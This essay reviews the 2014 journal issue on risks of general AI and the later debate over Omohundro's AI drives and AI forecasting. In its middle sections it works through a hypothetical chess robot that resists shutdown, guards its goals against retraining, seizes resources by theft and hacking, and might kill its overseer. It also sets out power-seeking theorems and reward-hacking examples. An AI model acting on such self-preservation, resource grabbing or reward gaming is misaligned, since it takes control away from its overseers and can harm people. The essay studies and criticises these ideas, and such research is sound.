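# The 2014 journal issue "Risks of General Artificial Intelligence" in hindsight

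## The 2012 Oxford conference and the journal issue that came from it

"Risks of General Artificial Intelligence" is a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI), a Taylor & Francis journal. It appeared in 2014 as volume 26, number 3, and contains nine papers and an editorial by the philosopher Vincent C. Müller. It covers what could go wrong if somebody builds a machine with human-level general ability or much more, and what people could do about it beforehand. The contributors wrote before large language models existed, so a reader in December 2026 can compare much of what they expected with systems now in use.

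### The conference

The papers came out of AGI-Impacts, a conference at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) organised it and held it jointly with AGI-12, the fifth annual research meeting on artificial general intelligence (AGI). FHI, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. AGI means a machine that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a human, unlike a system for one task such as chess.

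In the issue's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller (2014) describes nearly all AI work of the time as designed for single tasks. The AGI researchers wanted to return to the field's original, larger aim and thought that existing approaches would in principle achieve it. They had proposed linking their conference with the one on risk. The vast majority of their roughly 150 participants attended the risk conference, so the audience for its two days of talks on the dangers of AGI consisted largely of people who hoped to see AGI built.

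The call for papers, still on the event page of the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* conference, included questions about how to predict the impact of superintelligent machines, which research directions to avoid, and how to stay rigorous in a field without experiments. It also announced a prize for the best paper on AGI safety. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that soon renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the prize to Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, for a paper on unintended behaviour in powerful AI systems. Hibbard told Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, that IBM, Google, DARPA or some other organisation with large resources would create AI, and that the people studying its dangers were in a similar position to climate scientists.

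The organisers received 39 submissions by the deadline and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review. They also invited two keynote speakers, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Schneier spoke about how security depends on trust, and about those who undermine that trust, including state agents. Omohundro's talk covered more topics than the paper that followed. The talk's abstract, which Omohundro (2012) posted as *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, sorts bad agents into six classes, from poorly designed to sadistic, and ends with positive psychology and the economics of a society that would serve human values.

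Nine of these 13 contributions were printed: Omohundro's keynote and eight of the refereed papers. The other four either did not arrive on time or were rejected in a further review by Müller, who also checked everything with plagiarism software. The issue therefore omits some of what the audience heard, including Carl Shulman's talk on whether untrustworthy brain emulations could help to make trustworthy ones. FHI filmed several talks, and Shulman's is listed in a forum notice, *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*. Müller also dropped "impacts" from the title because most of the submissions dealt with risks rather than with impacts in general.

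### Expected utility, and a plane with a 3% chance of crashing

Much of the issue concerns one idealised kind of machine, which the authors took over from economics. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. For each action *a* open to it, the agent takes every possible outcome *o*, multiplies the utility of that outcome by its probability given the action, and adds up the results:

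EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the largest total. Omohundro calls such an agent rational. A real machine could only approximate the sum, because calculating it for every action would take far too much computation.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that any sequence of decisions can be described as maximising expected utility if the utility function is complicated enough. Calling an agent an expected-utility maximiser therefore predicts nothing about its behaviour unless one also assumes that the function is fairly simple. A language-model agent of 2026 fits the concept loosely at best. It is a neural network that developers trained first to predict text and then to do well at tasks. Nobody wrote it a utility function, and it takes its current goal from instructions in ordinary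 language.

Müller uses the same arithmetic to argue for studying the risk. If a plane you were about to board had a 3% chance of crashing, you would get off. Suppose that arriving is worth 10 to you, staying at home 0 and dying in a crash −1,000. Boarding then has an expected utility of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000, or about −20, so staying at home is much better. Human extinction is a far larger loss than one crash, so a 3% chance of it is more than enough to motivate research, and most research in science or philosophy has less at stake. The argument does not depend on AGI being near or on the AGI community being on the right track, though Müller grants that either would add urgency.

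This argument for paying attention is hard to fault, but it gives less support to any particular paper. Müller offers the 3% as an illustration, not an estimate. A passenger who gets off avoids the crash, but a philosopher who writes an article about superintelligence may change nothing.

Müller was open about that second difficulty. Nobody knew what form general AI would take or when it would come, and the AI of 2014 did little to narrow the possibilities. General AI might also be far more intelligent than the people studying it, so even knowing a lot about it might not let them predict or control it. Müller asked whether rigorous work was possible at all, and feared that the contributors' efforts would look more like "theological speculation" than like science or analytic philosophy. In the editorial he answered only that cautious progress is better than none. The complaint has lasted,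 and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, were still sorting through the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI.

### The nine papers

In the order of printing:

- Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, argues that rational systems, even a chess robot, will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and proposes to build up from limited systems with mathematical proofs of safety.
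- Armstrong and colleagues set out a method for judging predictions about AI and try it on five famous ones, among them Omohundro's own.
- Ted Goertzel, in "The path to more general artificial intelligence", expects progress over the next decade or more to depend increasingly on work towards general rather than one-task AI.
- Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, doubts that building moral rules or moral reasoning into machines can guarantee good behaviour, and thinks it would not suffice even if it could.
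- Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, examines wireheading, where an agent raises its own reward signal directly instead of doing what its designers wanted the reward to encourage.
- Ben Goertzel, in "GOLEM", describes a design that might keep its benevolent starting goals while it learns and improves itself.
- Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a machine to learn values from humans and other "mature" agents, and to use rewards only to get that learning started.
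- Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hopes to prove that any sufficiently rational and autonomous machine must accept a basic moral principle.
- Anders Sandberg, in "Ethics of brain emulations", asks whether a detailed computer simulation of a brain, say a laboratory animal's, could suffer or have rights.

Going by Müller's summaries, none of the nine dismissed the risk. Even Kornai, whose conclusion would be the most comforting if it held, starts from the premise that superintelligent machines pose an existential threat and that people cannot stop their arrival. They disagreed about how much Omohundro had shown and whether any of the proposed remedies would work.

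Armstrong and colleagues criticized Omohundro's argument. They accepted that AI systems could develop the tendencies he described, but held that his stronger claim, that such systems very likely would, rested on assumptions nobody had yet defended. Other contributors accepted Omohundro's earlier work and built on it. Potapov and Rodionov cited it to show that even a harmless-looking goal such as curiosity could lead a machine to grab computing resources. Kornai treated the freedom and well-being that every agent needs as a subset of the tendencies Omohundro had listed.

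The contributors were more critical of the proposed remedies. Yampolskiy concluded, contrary to what many others believed, that wireheading was an unsolved problem in self-improving machines above a certain capacity. Hibbard, the prize-winner, had wanted a machine first to learn safely what every human values and only then to act on it. Potapov and Rodionov objected that the first stage could never finish, because new people with unknown values keep being born. Kornai doubted that Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's plan to instil morality through carefully controlled machine learning could meet the standards of safety engineering. He also argued that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, would fail for machines able to follow the moral proof, provided that somebody first showed the proof to be free of error. Brundage's doubts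 about machine ethics also bear on Kornai's project and on Potapov and Rodionov's.

### Judgment Day, and 52 readers for GOLEM

Taylor & Francis promoted Omohundro's paper in April 2014 with a press release on the Cision newswire, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*. It warned that a chess computer might be a sore loser, referred to *The Terminator*, and mentioned the proposals for safe design only in its closing lines. Newspapers and websites then picked up the story. On 27 April, Omohundro (2014) announced in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* that the article had become the most downloaded in JETAI's history, and linked to 17 pieces of coverage in English, Spanish, French, Dutch and Romanian. He observed that most of them focused on the dangers and that some also discussed the approaches to safe development.

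The other authors had no such luck. The contents page of the Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence's *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives article views up to 9 June 2015:

| Paper | Views |
|---|---|
| Omohundro | 17,559 |
| Sandberg | 2,020 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 702 |
| Brundage | 526 |
| Ted Goertzel | 194 |
| Yampolskiy | 144 |
| Potapov and Rodionov | 97 |
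| Kornai | 62 |
| Ben Goertzel | 52 |

Omohundro's paper accounts for 82% of the total views. The publisher contributed to that gap by advertising the paper and making it free to read, and the counts leave out anyone who read a preprint elsewhere. Still, the public encountered the issue almost entirely as a story about a chess robot, while the papers on how to make such a machine safe had readers in the dozens or low hundreds. Scholars had barely reacted to any of the papers by then. The same page shows two citations each for Omohundro's and Kornai's papers, although their view counts differ by about 17,500.

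### The 2016 book

Müller (2016) reports in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the issue had about 20,000 downloads in the first year, and that the publishers therefore suggested turning it into a book. CRC Press published the book with all nine papers and two new chapters. Müller called it the first edited volume on the risks of AI, which is slightly overstated, since *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection that the editorial cites, already had a chapter on making AI friendly.

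In the meantime, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had signed a warning in the press, and many AI researchers were annoyed. The current and past presidents of the field's main academic association wrote that doomsday scenarios were closer to science fiction than to fact, but in the same statement they urged colleagues to study the risks.

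One of the new chapters, by Daniel Dewey, started from the danger of a rapid rise to superintelligence and looked for strategies against it. The other, by Mark Bishop, was the first contribution to reject the central worry. Bishop argued that machines will lack consciousness, understanding and insight, and so will never reach the abilities that worried the other contributors. The blurb for CRC Press' *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* summarises this as "no need to worry", because computers will stay in a state of "artificial stupidity", but that overstates his position. In the abstract of *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop agrees with Hawking that widespread use of autonomous machines carries an existential danger, and disagrees only about machines outsmarting people and making them redundant. He wanted people to focus on the military use of AI and to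 keep humans in the loop.

Müller saw a divide opening here between an "existential risks" side and a "normal ethics" side, and thought each was ignoring what the other knew. In his view, Bostrom had dismissed consciousness in a footnote, and the critics were learning nothing from AI's successes. Since either side could be wrong about whether superintelligence was coming, Müller argued for both studying the consequences and taking the arguments about limits seriously.

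### The institute and the contributors

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after several years in which Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had not let it hire or raise money. Its people had gone elsewhere well before that. Armstrong co-founded Aligned AI, an AI safety company, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had run the practical side of the 2012 conference, became executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI from 2018 to October 2024. Ben Goertzel founded SingularityNET, a project for a decentralised market in AI services. Omohundro was chief scientist of AIBrain, a company developing AI for conversation, robotics and music, when the podcast *How Researchers Changed the World* devoted an episode to the chess-robot paper. Müller became a professor at Erlangen and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ethics of Artificial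 Intelligence and Robotics*, which covers superintelligence last of its ten main themes, after others such as privacy, bias and employment.

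## Omohundro's chess robot and the dispute over AI drives

Omohundro argues that ordinary competition between companies and armies can lead to machines that steal, copy themselves and kill. In his account, competition pushes designers towards machines that behave roughly like expected utility maximisers. Such machines then acquire what he calls drives, which are subgoals that serve almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown. He claims that a system will act on these drives unless something counters them, and most of the later dispute is about that claim.

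### Why designers would build rational machines

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* and the excerpts posted with it, Omohundro uses Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system, to illustrate the pressure on designers. An interception takes two missiles at $50,000 each, while the incoming missile may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. The control system's designer has to weigh the expected harm against that $100,000. If a missile has a 1% chance of doing $2 million of damage, the expected harm is $20,000 and the system should let it through, but at 10% the figure is $200,000 and the system should fire. Lives depend on making such trade-offs consistently, and economists have shown that consistent choices under uncertainty amount to maximising some expected utility.

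Competition also removes people from decisions, because milliseconds matter in high-frequency trading and a missile-defence system that waits for a human may fire too late. Autonomous systems are cheap to copy, so the owner of one profitable automated business can soon run many.

Omohundro estimates that working out the best action in a straightforward way takes about N × S^N × A^N steps, for N decision points, S possible sensory inputs and A possible actions. With ten of each, that is 10²¹ steps. Real systems use approximations, which Omohundro expects to improve with computing power, from fixed responses through learning and deliberation to self-improvement. A weak system might be unable to act on its drives at first, but it would still tend to gather the resources to do so later.

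### The chess robot

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. This undercuts the assurance roboticists often give nervous visitors that they can always unplug a robot.

Omohundro gives no figures, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose the robot will win 100 games if it stays on, there is a 30% chance that somebody unplugs it at the start, and resisting always works but takes time in which the robot would have won 5 games.

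- Complying: 0.7 × 100 = 70 games expected
- Resisting: 100 − 5 = 95 games

The robot resists, and to change that, its designers would have to penalize resistance by more than 25 games. Without a penalty, it resists whenever the chance of unplugging is above 5%. A fixed penalty also becomes too small as the stakes grow. If the robot could win 10,000 games, complying would yield 7,000 and resisting 9,995, so the penalty would have to exceed 2,995.

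This calculation requires the robot to have a model of the world that includes its plug and the people who can pull it, but it doesn't require fear or a wish to live. An ordinary chess program, however well it plays, models only positions on a board. Omohundro's robot has the wider model and can act in the world. Because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder, it may kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it.

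Besides resisting being unplugged, the robot would keep copies of its data in several places and guard against intruders and deception. Omohundro thinks it would guard its utility function most carefully. If somebody tried to make it play checkers too, it would resist, because it would judge the change by its present goal, and the change would mean less chess. Omohundro allows exceptions. A system that has run out of money might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated military system might prefer altered goals to destruction.

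A system can also protect its goal by copying itself, since copies in other places can keep pursuing the goal if one is lost. Each copy would still tend to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

The chess robot's drive to acquire resources begins with harmless things such as chess books and tutors. Those cost money, and better play takes computing power, so robbing banks and breaking into computers both become useful. Resources are more useful early than late, which favours exploration, eventually in space. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft and murder as ways to get what others have, and also expects the drive to produce better energy technology.

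Efficiency is useful for a similar reason: the robot puts resources into a better search algorithm once and benefits in every later game. Omohundro adds a rule from economics, that a system should shift resources between its parts until an extra unit would be equally useful in each. Self-improvement goes further, with the system redesigning all of itself to serve its existing goal. When developers use AI to help build their next model, by contrast, people choose the direction.

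The chess robot, in Omohundro's words, would behave "like a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He did not think this was inevitable. He wrote that designers could include cooperative goals in the utility function, and that society could build laws and enforcement for machines as it has for people. He also proposed mathematical proofs of safety.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

Armstrong and colleagues' objection depends on separating a weak claim, that AI systems could develop the drives, from a strong one, that they very likely would. They found the weak claim nearly certain. Each step the chess computer takes towards more resources or a better design makes it better at achieving its existing goal. Only unusual or specially tailored goals would safely rule out such steps.

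Armstrong and colleagues offered humans as possible counterexamples to the strong claim. If an AI could have any motivation a human has, as the orthogonality thesis suggests, then people should have the drives common to nearly all intelligent agents. Yet many people reject high-powered careers, and few try to become more rational. The Puritan John Cotton even warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. The closest human to an expected utility maximiser is perhaps a financial trader, and then only at work. A defender of the strong claim must therefore hold either that generic superintelligent machines would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that ordinary people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues thought this might be true but saw no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

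Part of this counterexample is weak. Someone who gets drunk gives up clear thinking for pleasure, but clear thinking is only a means in Omohundro's scheme, and a maximiser would also trade a means for something it values in itself. People who turn down power are harder to reconcile with the scheme. Still, they are only loosely comparable to a powerful machine, because they have short lives and one body each, and other people can stop them.

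The critique also concerns exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice and tea to coffee, and will pay a dollar for each swap it likes. Starting with tea, it pays for juice, then coffee, then tea, and ends up with what it had at the start and three dollars less. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that any agent whose choices do not maximise some expected utility is open to similar losses. Omohundro inferred that an AI would tend to turn itself into a maximiser.

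Armstrong and colleagues gave several reasons why an agent might not turn itself into a utility maximiser. An agent that can only approximate the calculation would get only part of the benefit. The change also puts the agent's own values at risk, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything outside its utility function for the smallest gain inside it, so any value the agent failed to include could be lost for good. And people who are exploitable in theory seldom lose much in practice. They buy extended warranties, but they don't keep paying to swap one drink for another in a circle until they are bankrupt. The agent making the decision is not yet a maximiser, so it may tolerate small losses, like the warranty, that a maximiser would not. Agents might also agree to stay less than fully rational in order to get along.

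They did concede that the pressure is strongest in a competitive environment, where somebody is likely to exploit every weakness. The concession matters more for the JETAI paper printed beside theirs than for the paper they were criticising, Omohundro's "The basic AI drives" (2008). In the JETAI paper, much of the push towards rationality comes from designers under competition. A firm that sells a half-rational machine to an air force has a reason to make it more rational, even if the machine has no reason to reform itself.

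Competition gives less support to two other assumptions that Armstrong and colleagues identified. One is that realistic AI agents are similar enough for one generalisation to cover almost all of them, perhaps because their goals are all much simpler than human morality. The other is that the drives would be so strong that an agent would sacrifice anything else to them. Wanting more resources is a problem only if the agent gets them dangerously. Armstrong and colleagues still thought Omohundro's agent was a useful idealisation, like supply and demand curves in economics, because people could ask designers how and why their own system would differ from it.

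### Theorems about ideal agents

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) formalized the argument about resources mathematically. The universe in their model consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and it always finds the best strategy.

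Suppose an agent's utility does not depend on the state of one region, such as the one where humans live. If the agent can extract resources there without a lasting loss, and those resources make possible a better result elsewhere than it could get without them, every optimal strategy includes extracting something from that region. In a more general form of the chess robot's penalty, the agent may care a little about the human region, but it still interferes if, for example, the region's state can change its utility by at most 25 points and the resources would add more than 25 elsewhere.

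In their toy example, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it, to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions. If the other regions start with enough 0s to flip, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region that doesn't count toward this goal. If the region does count, the agent sets bits there to 1, may burn others, and leaves at most one 0. Either way, people who wanted a different pattern in the region would not get it.

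Some critics of Omohundro had replied that intelligent machines would cooperate, because trade is also useful for almost any goal. In the model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would. The conclusion is therefore about an agent with the power to take what it likes, and the model assumes that such an agent exists. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not difficult and that the model does not show when an agent with limited computing power would start to behave this way. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so it represents self-preservation only crudely.

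Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many goals would make such behaviour worthwhile. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule of action that collects the most reward, with later rewards weighted down by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. They defined the power of a state *s* as

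POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

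A small example shows how the argument about shutdown works. Suppose a robot must end up permanently in one of four states, shutdown or one of three in which it keeps running, and only the long run counts. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the robot does best by staying on, whatever the four numbers are. With 999 running states, shutdown would get the highest reward in one of every thousand assignments. Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind and applied them to the video game Pac-Man with its score removed, where most reward functions still make it optimal not to die straight away, because a living player can reach many more outcomes.

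This is a stronger result than an example with one robot, but it is a count of possible reward functions, and developers do not choose theirs at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they thought it might be hard to find one without bad incentives. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments, while trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. They conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not yet have a formal account of when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

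### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) builds on those gaps by separating three easily confused claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument that AI would cause human extinction needs the third claim, which is far stronger than the weak claim of 2014 and also stronger than the strong one, unless the drives in the strong claim are also ruthless.

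Thorstad challenges the theorems with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If there are 100 such states and three outside, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in 100 cases out of 103, so by the same counting most agents should enter and stay. Either designers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. If the agent would see this, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too.

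Thorstad also objects that swapping rewards around reveals little about any actual agent. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could in principle have had the opposite values and robbed her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Yet most people do not harm her, and luck alone does not explain why. Similarly, a machine that learns its values from reasonably good training is not equally likely to end up with every rearrangement of them.

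This seems right about the theorems, but it moves the dispute to what training does, where Thorstad's evidence is thinner. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. That answer counts against the idea that a machine would be too literal to understand an instruction. But the question was hypothetical and asked in a chat, and a model that can explain why an action is wrong may still take that action during a long task with real tools.

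In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) accepts that there is some truth in the drives argument but doubts how much it predicts. Tarsney argues that it is more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. In the chess example, a robot that can make sure nobody ever unplugs it has much more to gain from resisting than one that can only delay the roboticist for an afternoon.

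Bareis and colleagues raise a different objection. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, data, investment and politics on which any AI depends. A robot trying to acquire computing power would have to deal with all of these. The objection applies less to Omohundro than to most others, since the JETAI paper begins with military budgets and market competition, but it does apply to the mathematical models, in which resources are freely available.

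### Telling a drive from other misbehaviour

Misbehaviour in a trained system supports Omohundro only if it is a means to some other goal, which is harder to show than the misbehaviour itself. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Training had more likely taught it to value keys for themselves than given it a drive for resources, because the keys were no longer helping it open anything. Another agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This is reward hacking, which requires no subgoal of self-protection or power.

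Shutdown raises a similar difficulty. If a system is told to finish a list of tasks and to allow itself to be switched off, but it disables the switch, it may have reasoned like the chess robot or it may have taken the list to be the more important instruction. A clearer instruction would help to distinguish these explanations, and so would changing the stakes. With the figures used above, a maximiser starts to resist once the chance of unplugging passes 5%, and stops again if resisting would lose more games than it saves. A system that resists at the same rate whatever the odds is doing something else, which may be no less dangerous. A model that resists retraining is also hard to interpret, because it might be protecting its own goal or doing what it believes its developers want.

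Omohundro's warning about computer security makes two forecasts, one about the skill of AI systems and one about their motives. He illustrated how fragile software already was with the North American blackout of 2003, in which a programming error cut off power to 50 million people and cost $6 billion. He warned that autonomous systems might find more sophisticated security holes than human attackers do, and would probably do enormous damage if they had access to the internet. When a company has an AI search the company's code for flaws, the results are evidence only about skill. To be evidence about motive, a break-in has to be one that nobody asked for and that gained the system something it needed for its task.

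One clear case of a system protecting itself in order to achieve another goal is enough to confirm the weak claim. The strong claim is about how often this happens across the designs that people actually build, so even a high rate in one model is little evidence about other models. A model that accepts shutdown after being trained to do so does not refute the strong claim, because Omohundro's drives operate "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and such training is an attempt to contradict them. Evidence against the strong claim could come from a range of capable, goal-directed systems that accept shutdown and leave other people's resources alone without being trained to.

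## Forecasts of when and in what form general AI would arrive

Armstrong and colleagues' critique of AI drives was the last of five case studies in a paper mostly about forecasting. They had reasons to distrust dated forecasts before they looked at any. According to the research on expert judgement they summarise, experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster has all three advantages, but somebody who predicts the arrival of general AI does it once and may wait 30 years for the result.

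### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the online literature for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found 257, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong and colleagues took a median date for human-level AI from each of the 95. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The dates did not converge over time, and forecasts that had already failed looked much like those still open. Over a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The data did not support a popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

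The paper concludes that such timelines contain little useful information. The spread of predicted dates somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because two people who both said "in 20 years", one in 1960 and the other in 2010, count as 50 years apart. But the habit of saying "in about 20 years" is itself strong evidence against the forecasts, since a forecaster who keeps saying it will eventually be right without having learned anything. Predictions made this way in 1965 pointed to around 1985, which was badly wrong, while those made in 2012 pointed to 2027 to 2037, which looks quite sensible in December 2026.

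The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered something easier to check. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many specific predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers worked through them in random order and made 531 assessments, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011:

| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
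| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues call it impressive that 42% of the predictions were rated true or weakly true, since many were specific enough to fail easily. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself had given much higher scores, 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues therefore put more trust in the model behind the predictions, steady exponential growth in computing, than in Kurzweil's judgement.

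Armstrong and colleagues doubted part of Kurzweil's model. Kurzweil had extended the growth of computing into a law covering biological evolution and the whole history of technology, and they tested this law by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. A meteor could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution, so a law that fixes the timing of both is almost certainly wrong. It is much harder to imagine a modern technological civilisation in which computers failed to improve exponentially.

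### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Searle

Müller's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, reports that the five famous predictions turned out "poor, especially the optimistic ones", which is harsher than the paper it summarizes. Kurzweil was an optimist and did fairly well, and Omohundro's argument held up as a warning of what could happen. Only the Dartmouth proposal really fits the description, and even its authors' confidence was reasonable for the time, according to the paper.

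The Dartmouth proposal, written in 1955 for a summer workshop at the college, gave artificial intelligence its name. Ten researchers would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these tasks. They had worked with computers like the IBM 701, which had about nine kilobytes of memory, and had a record of breaking complex problems into simple models. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that none of the tasks had been completed "even today".

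That verdict is out of date. Language models use language fluently and apply abstractions across many subjects, and AI has helped to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for over a century. Self-improvement is the least complete of the four, since people still direct the research. The proposal still underestimated the time needed by decades. It also rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nobody wrote such a description for language. Developers instead trained networks on huge amounts of text, and they still can't fully explain what the networks learned.

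"Alchemy and AI", the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, described a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected trouble and disappointment. It also stressed ambiguity, context and the unconscious processes by which people recognise objects. Armstrong and colleagues found this astonishingly prescient, particularly from an outsider. But Dreyfus also concluded that nothing could be done directly towards intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers had beaten people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the systems of 2026 also run on digital chips, so this part of the forecast has failed. His diagnosis has lasted better, because the successful systems learned to handle context from examples rather than from rules written by programmers.

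John Searle's Chinese room is an odd thing to score, since Searle meant it to show that even perfect performance would not amount to understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for answering Chinese messages. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Armstrong and colleagues extracted three predictions from the intuitions behind this:

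- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people to design better AI.
- The symbolic AI of the time, which gave symbols labels such as "block" and "red", would not succeed.
- A project using brain-like components would be likelier to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, than one using ordinary programming, other things being equal.

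They counted the first two as correct because the field had moved away from symbolic AI. That shift supports the second but hardly the first. The later success of language models owed far more to training on large amounts of data than to philosophy.

The third was "too early to judge" in 2014. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to adopt a persona, as the human 73% of the time. Its artificial neurons are loosely modelled on real ones, but this doesn't support Searle, because they are software on ordinary chips and he denied that simulating a brain in software would produce understanding. Digital machines therefore passed the test first, although other things were not equal, because companies spent vastly more on them than anybody spent on brain-like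 hardware. The result doesn't affect Searle's main thesis, which places no limit on what a machine can do.

### Grind, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues argued that how far ahead anyone can forecast AI depends on whether building it takes grind or insight. Grind is hard work and resources applied to a problem when people can be confident that these will be enough. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the prime example. Insight is a new and unexpected idea, which more work doesn't guarantee. They regarded the difference as one of degree. If general AI needed insight, they argued, its date would be far more uncertain than extrapolations from computing power suggest.

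The paper's example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which it dates to 1885, although Bernhard Riemann published it in 1859. The hypothesis says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. If true, it would give the tightest possible bounds on how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. The paper argued that it is hard to see how anyone could predict when somebody would prove the hypothesis.

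On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes 175,187 files in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement certifying the result, explains how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

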